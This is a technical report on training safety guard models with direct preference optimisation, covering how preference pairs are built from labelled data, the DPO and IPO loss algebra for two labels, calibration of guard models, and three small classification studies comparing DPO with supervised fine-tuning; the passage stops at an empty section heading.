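# Direct preference optimisation for safety classifiers: how preference pairs are built and what the method assumes

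## Guard models, labelled data and the DPO loss

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of answers to the same input, in which the better answer is labelled "chosen" and the other "rejected". *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proposed it as a simpler way to do what developers of chat models were then doing with reinforcement learning. Since 2025 several teams have applied it to guard models, which judge whether a piece of text breaks a safety policy. The original paper tested DPO on summaries, dialogue and film reviews, where one answer is merely better than another, whereas a guard model's task has one correct answer, or at least one recorded in a dataset. Most peculiarities of DPO for safety classifiers come from that difference.

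### What a guard model reads and writes

*Safety Reconstructed* (2026) divides a guard model's work into prompt moderation, which classifies the user's request as safe or unsafe, and response moderation, which does the same for the chat model's reply, given the request. Some newer guards also classify reasoning traces, the text that a reasoning model generates before its reply.

Llama Guard, which Meta released in December 2023, set a pattern that many later guards follow. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) describes an input with four parts: a numbered list of harm categories with a description of what each allows and forbids, an instruction to judge either the user or the AI agent, the conversation itself, and the required output format. The guard writes "safe" or "unsafe" on the first line and, if the verdict is "unsafe", the codes of the violated categories on the second.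 In the paper's illustration, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and the agent suggests stealing one from a zoo. The guard passes the question and flags the reply as criminal planning. According to Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, developers must leave the reply out of the conversation when the guard is judging the prompt.

*Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), from the team behind the Qwen language models, gives "How to make a bomb" as an example of an unsafe training prompt. The team paired it with the safe prompt "How to make a cake" so that the guard model would not learn to treat the word "make" as a sign of danger. The bomb prompt is labelled "unsafe", and a good guard model gives the same verdict when it reads the policy and the prompt.

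Llama Guard's two verdict words, "safe" and "unsafe", are each a single token, so the first token determines the verdict. Meta explains in the model card that users can turn this token's probability into an "unsafe" score and choose their own threshold. A cautious operator might flag everything above 0.2, while one who wants fewer false alarms might set the threshold at 0.8.

Developers also use DPO to train chat models to refuse harmful requests. For a chat model, the chosen answer to the bomb prompt would be a refusal and the rejected answer would be instructions. This training changes the weights of the model that talks to the user, which is how *GLiGuard* (2026) distinguishes alignment from external moderation. A guard model gives a verdict, and the surrounding system acts on it. In the scheme *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (2026) describes, the system passes the prompt to the chat model if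 the guard classifies it as "safe" and otherwise returns a fixed refusal. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) adds that an operator may use the verdict for logging, routing and escalation. Evidence that DPO improves a chat model's refusals is therefore weak evidence about its effect on a guard model's verdicts.

### Supervised fine-tuning and the metrics

The usual way to train a guard is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which raises the probability of a given correct answer. For an input x and a correct answer y, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to y. If the training answer for the bomb prompt is only the label "unsafe", the loss falls towards zero as the probability of that label approaches one. Inan and colleagues trained Llama Guard this way on three quarters of a set of 13,997 annotated prompts and responses, in about one pass over the data. The Qwen team also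 used plain SFT for Qwen3Guard, with more than 1.19 million samples. A DPO stage normally comes after SFT, so its value depends on how much it improves an SFT model that is often already good.

Four measures recur in the results. Suppose a test set contains 100 unsafe and 900 safe prompts, and a guard model flags 90 of the unsafe ones and 45 of the safe ones.

- Precision is the share of flagged items that really are unsafe: 90 of 135, or 0.67.
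- Recall is the share of unsafe items that the guard flags: 90 of 100, or 0.90.
- The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, here 0.77.
- The false positive rate is the share of safe items that the guard flags: 45 of 900, or 0.05.

Even with a false positive rate of 5%, one flag in three is wrong, because safe prompts are so much more common than unsafe ones. F1 also leaves out the safe items the guard passes correctly, so it depends on the mix of safe and unsafe items in the test set.

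F1 also changes with the threshold, even when the model stays the same. Qwen3Guard has a third label, "controversial", which an operator can count as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). On the ToxicChat prompts, the 8-billion-parameter version scores an F1 of 68.9 in strict mode and 82.8 in loose mode. On the Aegis prompts, it scores 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode. The Qwen team's reported average of 90.0 for English prompts uses the better mode on each benchmark. The team also found that doubling the share of safe training examples made the guard more permissive on borderline items. A gain in F1 after further training may therefore come from better discrimination or only from a shifted boundary, and F1 alone does not show which.

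Some guards write reasoning before the verdict. In *Safety Through Reasoning*, Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025) fine-tuned the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the same data with and without reasoning. Reasoning raised average F1 slightly on standard safety benchmarks, from 0.832 to 0.841, and more on tests with unfamiliar, custom policies, from 0.845 to 0.878. Unrestricted reasoning took 171% more time per item than giving the label alone. This matters for DPO because the guard's answer may be one word or several hundred.

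### From a reward to a loss on pairs

DPO starts from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers fit a reward model to human preferences and then train the language model to earn a high reward. Write r(x, y) for the reward of answer y to input x, π for the model's probabilities, and π_ref for those of the reference model, a frozen copy usually taken after SFT. The RLHF objective is

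```
maximise over π:   E[ r(x, y) ]  −  β · KL( π ‖ π_ref )
```

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average log-ratio between the new model's probabilities and the reference model's. It penalises the new model for moving away from the reference model, and β sets the strength of the penalty, so a small β permits large changes.

This problem has an exact solution. If both terms go under one average, the objective becomes a constant minus β times the divergence between π and one particular distribution. The divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when the two coincide, so that distribution is the optimum:

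```
π_r(y|x)  =  π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / β )  /  Z(x)
```

The optimal model multiplies each answer's reference probability by exp(reward/β), and Z(x) rescales the results so that they sum to one. With β at 0.1, a reward advantage of 0.1 multiplies the odds of one answer against another by e, about 2.7. Computing Z(x) requires summing over every possible answer, which is infeasible for free text.

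Rafailov and colleagues turned the equation round. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

```
r(x, y)  =  β · log( π_r(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )  +  β · log Z(x)
```

so that any reward can be written as β times a log-probability ratio, plus a term that depends on the input alone.

The link to data is the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 model of paired comparisons. It makes the chance of preferring one answer a logistic function of the difference in reward. With y_w for the chosen answer and y_l for the rejected one,

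```
P( y_w preferred to y_l )  =  σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) )
σ(t)  =  1 / ( 1 + exp(−t) )
```

Equal rewards give a probability of one half, and a difference of 2 gives 0.88. Because only the difference matters and both answers share the same input, the awkward β · log Z(x) cancels. What remains contains nothing except the probabilities of two answers under two models. Replacing the optimal model by the model in training, π_θ, and maximising the likelihood of the recorded preferences gives the DPO loss:

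```
L  =  − E[ log σ( β · m ) ]
m  =  log( π_θ(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) )  −  log( π_θ(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) )
```

The margin m measures how much more the model has raised the log-probability of the chosen answer than that of the rejected one, relative to the reference model. Training normally begins from the reference model, so m starts at zero and the loss at log 2, about 0.69 per pair. Developers don't need a separate reward model or fresh samples during training. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, point out that the resulting objective has the form of ordinary logistic prediction, where the target is which of two answers someone preferred.

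The gradient shows what a training step does:

```
∇L  =  − β · E[ σ( −β · m ) · ( ∇ log π_θ(y_w|x) − ∇ log π_θ(y_l|x) ) ]
```

Each step pushes the log-probability of the chosen answer up and that of the rejected answer down. The step's weight is large when the model's implied reward ranks the pair wrongly and small when it ranks the pair correctly. The weight starts at one half. At β = 0.1, the default of Rafailov and colleagues, it is still 0.27 when the margin reaches 10, which means the odds between the two answers have changed by a factor of about 22,000. Rafailov and colleagues report that a version without the weight can make the language model degenerate.

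SFT only pushes up the probability of the correct answer. DPO also pushes down the probability of a specific wrong answer, but its loss constrains only the difference between the two. As Wills and colleagues note, both answers can therefore lose probability while the margin grows.

### What the derivation assumes

Each step above relied on something, and guard data strain some of these assumptions more than others.

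DPO assumes that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, in which, as Wills and colleagues note, every preference has a probability strictly between zero and one. People comparing two summaries do disagree, but the label for the bomb prompt is fixed, so "unsafe" beats "safe" every time. A preference probability of exactly one corresponds to an infinite reward difference. *Simultaneous Reward Distillation and Preference Learning* (2024) shows that DPO's implied reward gap then tends to infinity whatever the value of β. The penalty for leaving the reference model therefore sets no final limit on how far the model moves, and in practice the learning rate and the number of steps have to limit it. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes one response, identity preference optimisation (IPO), as an attempt to do without Bradley-Terry. IPO's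 loss is the squared difference between β · m and one half, so β · m has a finite target.

Bradley-Terry also requires that, for any three answers A, B and C, the log-odds of preferring A to B, B to C and C to A sum to zero. Wills and colleagues prove that a score for each answer can reproduce the preferences only if this condition holds, and that a larger network does not help if it fails. When the only possible answers are two bare labels, the condition holds trivially because there is no third answer. It matters when the answers include written explanations, which can be better or worse in several ways at once.

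The reference model must give both answers nonzero probability, since otherwise the log-ratios are undefined. Language models formally meet this requirement because they give every token some probability. In *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue for a stronger requirement, which is that the log-ratio of chosen to rejected under the reference model must exceed the negative of the true reward difference divided by β. Suppose the reference model makes the rejected answer nine times as likely as the chosen one, while the reward difference and β are both 0.1. The RLHF optimum improves the chosen answer's odds by a factor of 2.7 but still favours the rejected answer by more than three to one. In this case, DPO and RLHF no longer solve the same problem, and the DPO loss can fall while the model continues to prefer the rejected answer.

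How far this applies to guards is debatable. If the labelled verdict is always preferred, the reward difference has no finite value and the inequality of Yang and colleagues holds automatically. Their practical warning still applies, because training may stop at a positive margin while the verdict remains wrong. They also argue that the gradient shrinks as the margin grows and leaves the model stuck, but this looks less serious at common settings. With β at 0.1, the gradient's weight falls only from 0.50 to about 0.45 as training brings nine-to-one odds against the correct verdict to even.

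The preference pairs must cover the answers the model might give. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) shows that even an infinite offline dataset determines the DPO solution only on answers that the dataset contains. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) proves that without coverage of all possible answers, a model can fit the recorded preferences and still do arbitrarily badly on the RLHF objective, because it can assign high probability to answers that nobody compared. Two labels cover nearly everything a label-only guard should write, but a few pairs of explanations cover very little of what a reasoning guard might write. In the original DPO recipe, both answers are sampled from the reference model, which at least keeps the comparisons close to what the model produces.

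Finally, DPO assumes that the model can represent the optimum. The derivation lets π take any value for any input, but a real network uses the same weights for the bomb prompt and the cake prompt. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) shows that DPO then finds the nearest reward function the network can express, and that "nearest" depends on how often each kind of pair occurs in the data. Even with perfect coverage, the order of two answers can reverse and the average reward can fall. Anyone building a guard therefore has to choose the proportions of the preference data deliberately.

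### One label where DPO needs two answers

A DPO dataset consists of triples of an input, a chosen answer and a rejected answer, in the notation of Liu, Fang and colleagues' *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025). Safety datasets are structured differently. *ExpGuard* (2026) gives the size of the WildGuard training data as 48,783 prompts and 37,976 prompt-response pairs. Each of these pairs is a labelled prompt and reply, not a preference pair. To build Llama Guard's dataset, Inan and colleagues started from Anthropic's human preference data on harmlessness, kept the first user prompt of each conversation and discarded the assistant's replies. They then generated new replies and had Meta's expert testers label prompts and replies as safe or unsafe, which produced a labelled dataset suited to SFT.

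Rafailov and colleagues built their own preference pairs for their film-review experiment. They sampled four continuations for each of 25,000 openings and ranked them with a sentiment classifier, which gave six pairs per opening. A guard model is itself the classifier, and its training data label a prompt about bombs "unsafe" but include no worse answer to pair with that label. If the guard also has to write out its reasoning, the chosen answer is incomplete too, because the data contain only the label. Sreedhar and colleagues therefore generated the reasoning with a larger model, DeepSeek-R1, which they gave the correct label in advance.

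Builders of guard models therefore have to supply the rejected answer. They have used the opposite label, a written explanation for the wrong verdict, the model's own errors, or the answer of an annotator who disagreed with the majority. The model's own errors can be scarce. When Sreedhar and colleagues sampled four verdicts per training item from a guard they had already fine-tuned, all four were correct for 85% of the items, leaving no error to use as the rejected answer.

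## What the loss does when the two answers are "safe" and "unsafe"

The easiest rejected answer to produce is the opposite label. The bomb prompt then has "unsafe" as its chosen answer and "safe" as its rejected one, and any labelled dataset becomes a preference dataset with no further work. With one-token answers, the DPO loss is simple enough to analyse by hand. Apart from the theorems credited to named authors, the algebra below is this report's own and only substitutes the two labels into the loss of Rafailov and colleagues.

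### The two-label loss

Let L, which stood for the loss earlier, now be the guard's log-odds on an input, meaning the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "unsafe" to the probability of "safe". A guard that outputs the more likely label flags the input when L is above zero. Counting only the two labels, an L of 2 corresponds to a probability of 0.88 for "unsafe" and an L of 5 to 0.993. Let R be the same quantity for the reference model, and let y be +1 if the recorded label is "unsafe" and −1 if it is "safe".

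For an "unsafe" label the margin m is L − R. For a "safe" label the chosen and rejected answers swap places, so the margin is R − L. One formula covers both cases:

```
DPO loss  =  − log σ( y · β · (L − R) )
```

This is logistic regression, except that the loss subtracts the reference model's log-odds from L as an offset and scales the difference by β. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) splits the general DPO loss in the same way, into a log-ratio for the model and one for the reference.

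SFT on the same labels has neither modification, but it has an extra term. If V is the total probability that the guard gives to "safe" and "unsafe" together, then

```
SFT loss  =  − log σ( y · L )  −  log V
```

The SFT loss penalises any probability that the guard gives to tokens other than "safe" and "unsafe", but the DPO loss does not. Suppose a guard gives "unsafe" 0.90 and "safe" 0.10, and further training lowers these to 0.09 and 0.01 by moving the rest of the probability to other tokens. The log-odds are still 2.2, so the DPO loss is unchanged, while the SFT loss for the label "unsafe" rises from 0.11 to 2.4.

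The two-label formula is exact only for one-token answers. In Llama Guard's format, category codes follow the word "unsafe", and their log-probabilities also count toward the margin. Training could lower the loss by making the right code more likely after "unsafe" without changing the verdict.

### When annotators disagree

Suppose a share p of annotators call an input "unsafe", and the dataset contains preference pairs in that proportion. The average DPO loss is lowest where σ(β(L − R)) equals p, which gives

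```
L  =  R  +  logit(p) / β          logit(p) = log( p / (1 − p) )
```

Chen and colleagues prove this result for any two answers, for a model that optimises either DPO or RLHF perfectly. The SFT optimum is L = logit(p), so if 70% of annotators say "unsafe", an ideal SFT guard gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.70. DPO divides the logit by β, so with p at 0.7, β at 0.1 and an undecided reference model (R = 0), L is 8.5 and the probability of "unsafe" is about 0.9998.

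| Share of annotators saying "unsafe" | Optimal probability, β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.88 |
| 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.9998 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.99 | above 0.999999 |

All these values assume R = 0. After SFT on the same votes, the reference model would already have R = logit(p), and DPO with β = 0.1 would add another 10 × logit(p). A 70% majority would then produce log-odds of 9.3.

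For a chat model, this sharpening is often desirable. If 70% of people prefer one summary, the developer may want the model to write that summary nearly every time. Sharpening also causes no problem when a guard's operator uses only the verdict, because 0.70 and 0.9998 both lead to a flag. It becomes a problem when someone reads the probability as a degree of confidence. An operator can still recover the annotators' split, since σ(β(L − R)) equals p at the optimum, but would have to keep the reference model and run both models on every input.

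The worked numbers describe an endpoint that real training may never reach. They also assume that the dataset records split votes, but many safety datasets give each item a single label. Liu and colleagues observe in their survey that conventional DPO assumes that all annotators have the same preferences and so skews models towards the majority. Chen and colleagues warn against treating a preference as undisputed when the dataset contains only one person's vote. Even several votes can miss a dispute. If 80% of all annotators would call an input "unsafe", three chosen at random will all say "unsafe" 51% of the time, and the dataset will then show no disagreement.

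### When every label is undisputed

When p is one, logit(p) is infinite, so no finite L is best. This is the two-label form of the infinite reward gap described earlier, which the penalty for leaving the reference model does not ultimately limit. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) gives a minimal example with two answers, each with probability one half under the reference model. In this example, DPO's optimum gives the preferred answer probability one at every setting of β.

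They also simulated a choice among three answers, with one recorded preference for each pair and 18,000 optimisation steps. At every penalty strength they tried, DPO converged on the answer that won both its comparisons. When an answer had no wins in the data, DPO drove its probability to zero. They suggest that RLHF resists this better because its separate reward model tends to underfit. The rewards then stay finite, so the penalty can still limit how far the policy moves. DPO has no separate reward model, so it lacks this accidental protection.

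SFT can also produce runaway confidence, because the first term of its loss keeps falling as L grows. With a small β, though, DPO keeps making verdicts more confident long after SFT would have nearly stopped. Under SFT, the push on the log-odds falls to about 1% of its strength at even odds by the time L reaches 5. Under DPO with β at 0.1, the same reduction takes a margin of 50.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues trace the problem to the logit, which turns a preference probability close to one into an arbitrarily large reward. Their remedy, the squared IPO loss mentioned earlier, uses the preference probability itself, which cannot exceed one. For two labels it becomes

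```
IPO loss  =  ( y · β · (L − R)  −  1/2 )²
```

up to a constant factor, and for an undisputed label it is lowest at L = R + y/(2β). If R is zero and the label is "unsafe", the optimal probability is 0.993 for β at 0.1 and 0.62 for β at 1, so β once again controls how far the guard moves. For a 70% majority and β at 0.1, IPO's optimum is 0.88. That is much less extreme than DPO's 0.9998, though still well above the annotators' 0.70.

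The drawback is that IPO targets the same shift on every undisputed input, wherever the reference model started. For an "unsafe" prompt with R at −6 and β at 0.1, IPO's target is L = −1, so the guard can reach zero loss and still pass the prompt as safe. Chen and colleagues prove that if the reference model favours the wrong answer by more than the target margin, zero IPO loss guarantees a wrong ranking. IPO also leaves the third-answer problem unsolved because, as *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out, it controls the ratio between the two answers but not the probability of each. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested IPO only on toy problems with three or four possible answers and left language models to future work. For a guard, IPO looks most useful when the reference model's mistakes are mild and someone will read the scores.

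### Equal weights at the first step

The two losses also distribute their effort differently across a dataset. A training step pushes the log-odds towards the recorded label with a strength of

```
SFT:   σ( − y · L )
DPO:   β · σ( − y · β · (L − R) )
```

Under SFT the strength is the share of probability on the wrong label, so it is greatest on the guard's mistakes. DPO training begins with L equal to R on every input, so the strength starts at β/2 for every pair, whether or not the guard already classifies the input correctly.

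This is consistent with Rafailov and colleagues' description of DPO as giving more weight to pairs that the implied reward ranks wrongly, because the implied reward measures only the change since the reference model. At the first step it is zero for both answers, so it doesn't show where the reference model was wrong.

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 pairs. The guard already classifies 900 of them correctly, with log-odds of 5 in favour of the correct label, and gets the other 100 wrong by log-odds of 1. Under SFT, the 100 mistakes account for 92% of the total gradient weight. At the first DPO step, they account for 10%. The pairs' weights separate later, but slowly and according to how far each pair's log-odds have moved.

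The choice of pairs matters more for DPO than the choice of examples does for SFT. If Sreedhar and colleagues had paired every label with its opposite, most of DPO's early training would have gone to the 85% of items that their guard already judged correctly every time. Keeping only the hard examples restores some of the emphasis on errors that SFT provides automatically.

Equal weighting also has advantages. If a dataset labels a harmless prompt "unsafe", a good guard will disagree with the label, so SFT will give that example the most weight. DPO initially gives it no more weight than any other pair. Training on pairs the guard already gets right may also help keep its verdicts from changing, because all inputs share the same network parameters.

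### A low loss with the wrong verdict

The loss measures movement from R, so it can be small while the guard is still wrong. Suppose the true label is "unsafe", the reference model has R = −3, and DPO with β = 1 raises the log-odds to L = −0.5. The margin is 2.5, and the loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.08. The probability of "unsafe" has risen only from 0.05 to 0.38, so the guard still passes the prompt.

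Chen and colleagues give the exact condition for the trained model to favour the right answer. If the reference model favours the wrong one by log-odds of c, the loss on that pair must be at most −log σ(βc). In the example, c is 3 and β is 1, so the loss has to fall to 0.049. With β at 0.1, the threshold would be 0.55. A builder therefore can't use a single loss value to check that the verdicts are right, because the required value depends on β and on the reference model's error for each input. Chen and colleagues also distinguish two accuracy measures. Reward accuracy counts a pair as correct when its margin is positive. Ranking accuracy requires the model to give the chosen answer at least as much probability as the rejected one, so for a guard that outputs only a label, it is the accuracy of the verdicts. The example pair counts as correct under reward accuracy but not under ranking accuracy.

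Their experiments suggest that the gap is large for free text. They trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B with DPO on Anthropic's human preference data, using three random seeds for each model, and tracked 1,000 training pairs through each run. In the Pythia run they report in most detail, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the initially wrong rankings by the time validation loss was lowest. The loss fell mostly because margins grew on pairs the model already ranked correctly. Ranking accuracy improved substantially only long after the model had begun to overfit.

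Publicly released models also rank many preference pairs incorrectly. On a validation set with several human votes per pair, Zephyr-7B-DPO ranked 54% of the pairs correctly after an adjustment for answer length. Chen and colleagues calculated that a model at the optimum of the DPO objective would rank a median of 98% correctly across the values of β they considered.

There are two reasons to expect better results from a guard that outputs only a label. First, the log-probability of a long answer is a sum over many tokens, so the reference model's preference for the wrong answer can reach tens of units, and Chen and colleagues found that the hard pairs were substantially longer. With single-token answers, c is only 4.6 even when the reference model gives the wrong label a probability of 99%. Second, SFT does more for a guard. Chen and colleagues found that fine-tuning on the preferred completions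 barely improved their models' rankings, because it gave no information about the rejected ones. When two labels share nearly all the probability, raising the correct one necessarily lowers the other.

However, some of the errors that remain after SFT may have a large c. The analysis of long answers also applies to a guard that writes an explanation before its verdict. Chen and colleagues used a single preference dataset and no classification task, so their figure of under 10% is a reason to check a guard's verdicts directly, not an estimate of how many wrong verdicts DPO will correct.

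They also tried a loss that multiplies the reference term by a factor γ between 0 and 2. With two labels and γ at zero, the loss becomes −log σ(yβL). This removes the offset and the equal initial weights, leaving something close to SFT without its penalty on answers other than the two labels. In their free-text experiments, however, ranking accuracy tracked the quality of the generated answers better when the reference term was stronger. As the model moved far from its reference, its rankings kept improving while a GPT-4 judge preferred its answers less often. This is a reason for caution with guards that write explanations, but much less so with guards that write a single word.

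### Unequal error costs

The standard loss treats a missed bomb recipe and a blocked cake recipe as equally bad. A developer can change this by multiplying the loss on "unsafe" pairs by a weight w. The optimum becomes

```
L  =  R  +  ( logit(p) + log w ) / β
```

When R is zero, the verdict changes at p = 1/(1 + w). Raising w from 1 to 10 therefore moves this threshold from p = 0.5 to about p = 0.09, for any β. The guard then flags an input if more than one annotator in eleven would call it unsafe. Including each "unsafe" pair ten times has the same effect on the average loss.

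A reference model that favours one answer also shifts the decision point. If R is −3 and w is still 10, the verdict changes at p = 0.12 when β is 0.1, which is close to the intended value. When β is 1, it changes at p = 0.67, because the reference model's preference more than cancels the weight. A developer who wants the relative seriousness of the two errors to determine the verdict therefore needs either a small β or a reference model that already reflects it.

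Weights have even less effect on the optimal L when the labels are undisputed. The optimum is then positive or negative infinity, and no finite w changes that. The weight can still affect the speed of training and the compromises that a network with shared parameters makes between similar inputs, but its effect on the final boundary has to be measured.

The usual alternative is to keep the loss unchanged and adjust the threshold after training. If missing an unsafe input is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the operator should flag every input whose probability p of being unsafe is above 0.09. This works only if the guard's score is close to p, and DPO's sharpening moves the score away from it. At the optimum with β at 0.1 and R at zero, an input with p = 0.09 gets a score of about one in ten billion. The two operators described earlier, with thresholds of 0.2 and 0.8, would disagree only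 about inputs for which p lies between 0.47 and 0.53. An operator can still set a threshold on the log-odds, which preserve the differences between inputs, but would need labelled data to find the right value.

### How well guard models are calibrated

A guard is calibrated if, among the verdicts it gives with 90% confidence, about 90% are correct. The standard measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). It groups verdicts into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of verdicts. If a guard is 95% confident on 100 inputs and right on 80, that bin has a gap of 15 percentage points.

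Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, measured the calibration of nine guard models on 12 benchmarks. They computed confidence from the label tokens alone, which for two labels means σ(L), so their scores would not reflect any probability lost to other tokens. The lowest average expected calibration error (ECE) was 14.4% for prompts, from WildGuard, and 11.4% for responses, from MD-Judge, while the original Llama Guard had 28.5% for prompts. Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard gave most of their verdicts on WildGuard's test prompts with confidence above 90%.

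A classifier can be accurate and still poorly calibrated. On prompts containing jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into ignoring its safety training, WildGuard reached an F1 of 92.8% with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 34.9%.

Liu and colleagues tested several corrections applied after training, two of which correspond to the scale and offset in the DPO loss. Temperature scaling divides the log-odds by a constant T, fitted on labelled data. If DPO had reached its optimum with R at zero, a T of 1/β would restore the annotators' shares exactly. Contextual calibration subtracts the guard's log-odds for an empty input, which removes a constant bias towards one label.

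Neither repair was reliable. A temperature fitted on one small benchmark lowered the average ECE on responses from 17.8% to 14.6% for HarmBench's Mistral classifier but raised it from 11.4% to 14.5% for MD-Judge. On prompts, contextual calibration lowered the average ECE from 22.9% to 20.0% for Llama Guard 2 but raised it from 14.4% to 24.1% for WildGuard. One reason is that the errors vary with the input, which no constant T or offset can correct. When Liu and colleagues replaced the chat model's reply with a blank, Llama Guard 3 gave "safe" an average probability of 63% after safe prompts and 16% after unsafe ones, although a blank reply is harmless in both cases.

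More recent measurements also find large differences in calibration between guards. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) reports an ECE of 4.3% for a label-only guard for images and text, and 1.5% after temperature scaling. A reasoning guard in the same comparison put 99.8% of its scores at zero or one, and it kept only about a tenth of its recall when the threshold had to limit false positives to 1%. *Safety Reconstructed* found the lowest average ECE, 8.75%, in LLaDA-Guard, which scores inputs by class-conditional generation instead of predicting a label directly. Qwen3Guard was among the strongest classifiers in that comparison but made more errors with confidence above 90%. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) reports that self-supervised training that makes a guard's scores more stable across paraphrases also improves calibration.

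None of these figures separates the effect of DPO from that of SFT. Liu and colleagues studied instruction-tuned guards without comparing SFT and DPO versions of the same model, and the Qwen team trained Qwen3Guard with plain SFT. Overconfidence is therefore common even without DPO. A developer could easily test whether DPO makes it worse, as the two-label algebra predicts for small β, by measuring the ECE of one SFT guard before and after DPO on the same labels and checking whether the best-fitting temperature rises.

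## Three classification studies that trained DPO on bare labels

With two labels, the DPO loss is a shifted and rescaled version of the SFT loss, so DPO on bare labels should have roughly the same effect as more SFT. Three studies have compared the two methods on classification tasks, though none trained a guard model. All three used the recorded label as the chosen answer and a wrong label as the rejected one.

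### The tasks and the pairs

*Extreme Speech Classification in the Era of LLMs* (Mahajan and Rangaswamy, 2025) has the task closest to a guard's. Mahajan and Rangaswamy trained models to sort Indian examples of extreme speech into three classes: derogatory, exclusionary and dangerous. They used 3,156 of their 4,933 labelled examples for SFT, 790 for DPO and 987 for testing. The model answered with a single digit for the class. They also tried SFT with written justifications, but labels alone worked better. For DPO, they ran the fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on the 790 examples and used the wrong class with the highest probability as the rejected answer. For example, if the recorded label was "dangerous" and the model gave 0.4 to "exclusionary" and 0.1 to "derogatory", the rejected answer was "exclusionary".

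*Fine Tuning Large Language Models for Medicine* (Savage, Ma and colleagues, 2024) compared SFT and DPO on five medical tasks with Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. The simplest task was to distinguish patients with a urinary tract infection from patients who only had white blood cells in their urine. GPT-4 wrote 800 cases and three physicians edited them. Of these, 300 were used for training, 300 for validation and model selection, and 200 for testing. SFT and DPO used the same examples. For DPO, the rejected answer was the diagnosis the physician had not chosen.

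In *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*, Feng and Yang (2026) trained GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, to recognise whether two Quora questions mean the same thing. They had 283,011 question pairs for training and 40,430 for development. They added an output layer that scores only the two labels, so the model generates no text in this task.

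| Task | Model | Items scored | F1 after SFT | F1 after SFT and DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme speech | Llama 3.1 8B | 987 | 69.52 | 68.40 |
| Urinary tract infection | Llama 3 8B | 200 | 98 | 95 |
| Urinary tract infection | Mistral 7B | 200 | 97 | 97 |
| Paraphrase | GPT-2 | 40,430 | 89.21 | 89.43 |

F1 scores in this section are out of 100. The extreme speech and paraphrase scores are macro-F1, the unweighted average of the F1 scores for each class.

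Mahajan and Rangaswamy conclude that DPO offers no benefit over SFT for text classification. Savage and colleagues conclude more narrowly that SFT is enough when the criteria are simple and explicit. Feng and Yang found small gains, which they treat as descriptive because they ran each setting once.

### What the differences can show

The 1.1-point gap in the extreme speech study is smaller than the margin of error, which is about 3 points for an accuracy near 70% on 987 items. Macro-F1 is usually no more precise. On the same test, the fine-tuned 70B Llama scored 68.20 and the 8B model scored 69.52, but that difference alone is not enough evidence that larger models are worse at this task.

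Repeated DPO runs also indicate how noisy the scores are. Gupta, Kumar and Sinha (2026), in *BITS Pilani at SemEval-2026 Task 9*, trained models to detect polarising social media posts. They ran DPO on the same 299 pairs with nine values of β, and macro-F1 on 1,452 test posts ranged from 80.65 to 81.62, with no clear trend in β. Nearly identical runs can therefore differ by about one point. The extreme speech result is good evidence against a large gain from DPO, but it can't establish a small loss or rule out a small gain.

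That study also lacks an SFT run on the 790 labelled examples that only the DPO model received, which gave it a quarter more data than the SFT model. Without this run, which would have needed little compute, it is hard to tell whether DPO made poor use of the extra labels or the labels had little to add. With three classes, each pair also compares the correct class with only one of the two wrong ones, so DPO can raise the probability of the other wrong class without any direct penalty.

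The infection task has a different problem. SFT left almost nothing to improve. If half of the 200 test cases were positive, as in the generated set, Llama's F1 of 98 means about four errors. Savage and colleagues compared the models with McNemar's test, which uses only the cases that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. If DPO had corrected all four errors and made no new ones, an exact version of the test would have given p = 0.125. Correcting all of Mistral's errors, about six, would have given 0.03. Both values are above the study's threshold of 0.01, which was set to allow for testing several tasks. We can therefore learn very little from the reported p-value of 0.55 for Llama, since no improvement could have counted as significant.

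Feng and Yang scored far more items, so sampling error matters less. Their best run, with nine epochs of SFT followed by DPO, reached an accuracy of 90.05%, against 89.87% for SFT alone, a gain of 73 correct answers out of 40,430. But they chose the best epoch using the same development set on which they report scores. In their earlier search for settings, DPO from the same SFT checkpoint with the same β and learning rate reached only 89.75%, below SFT alone. The two DPO runs differ by 0.30 percentage points, which is more than the 0.18-point gain over SFT.

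### DPO without a reference model

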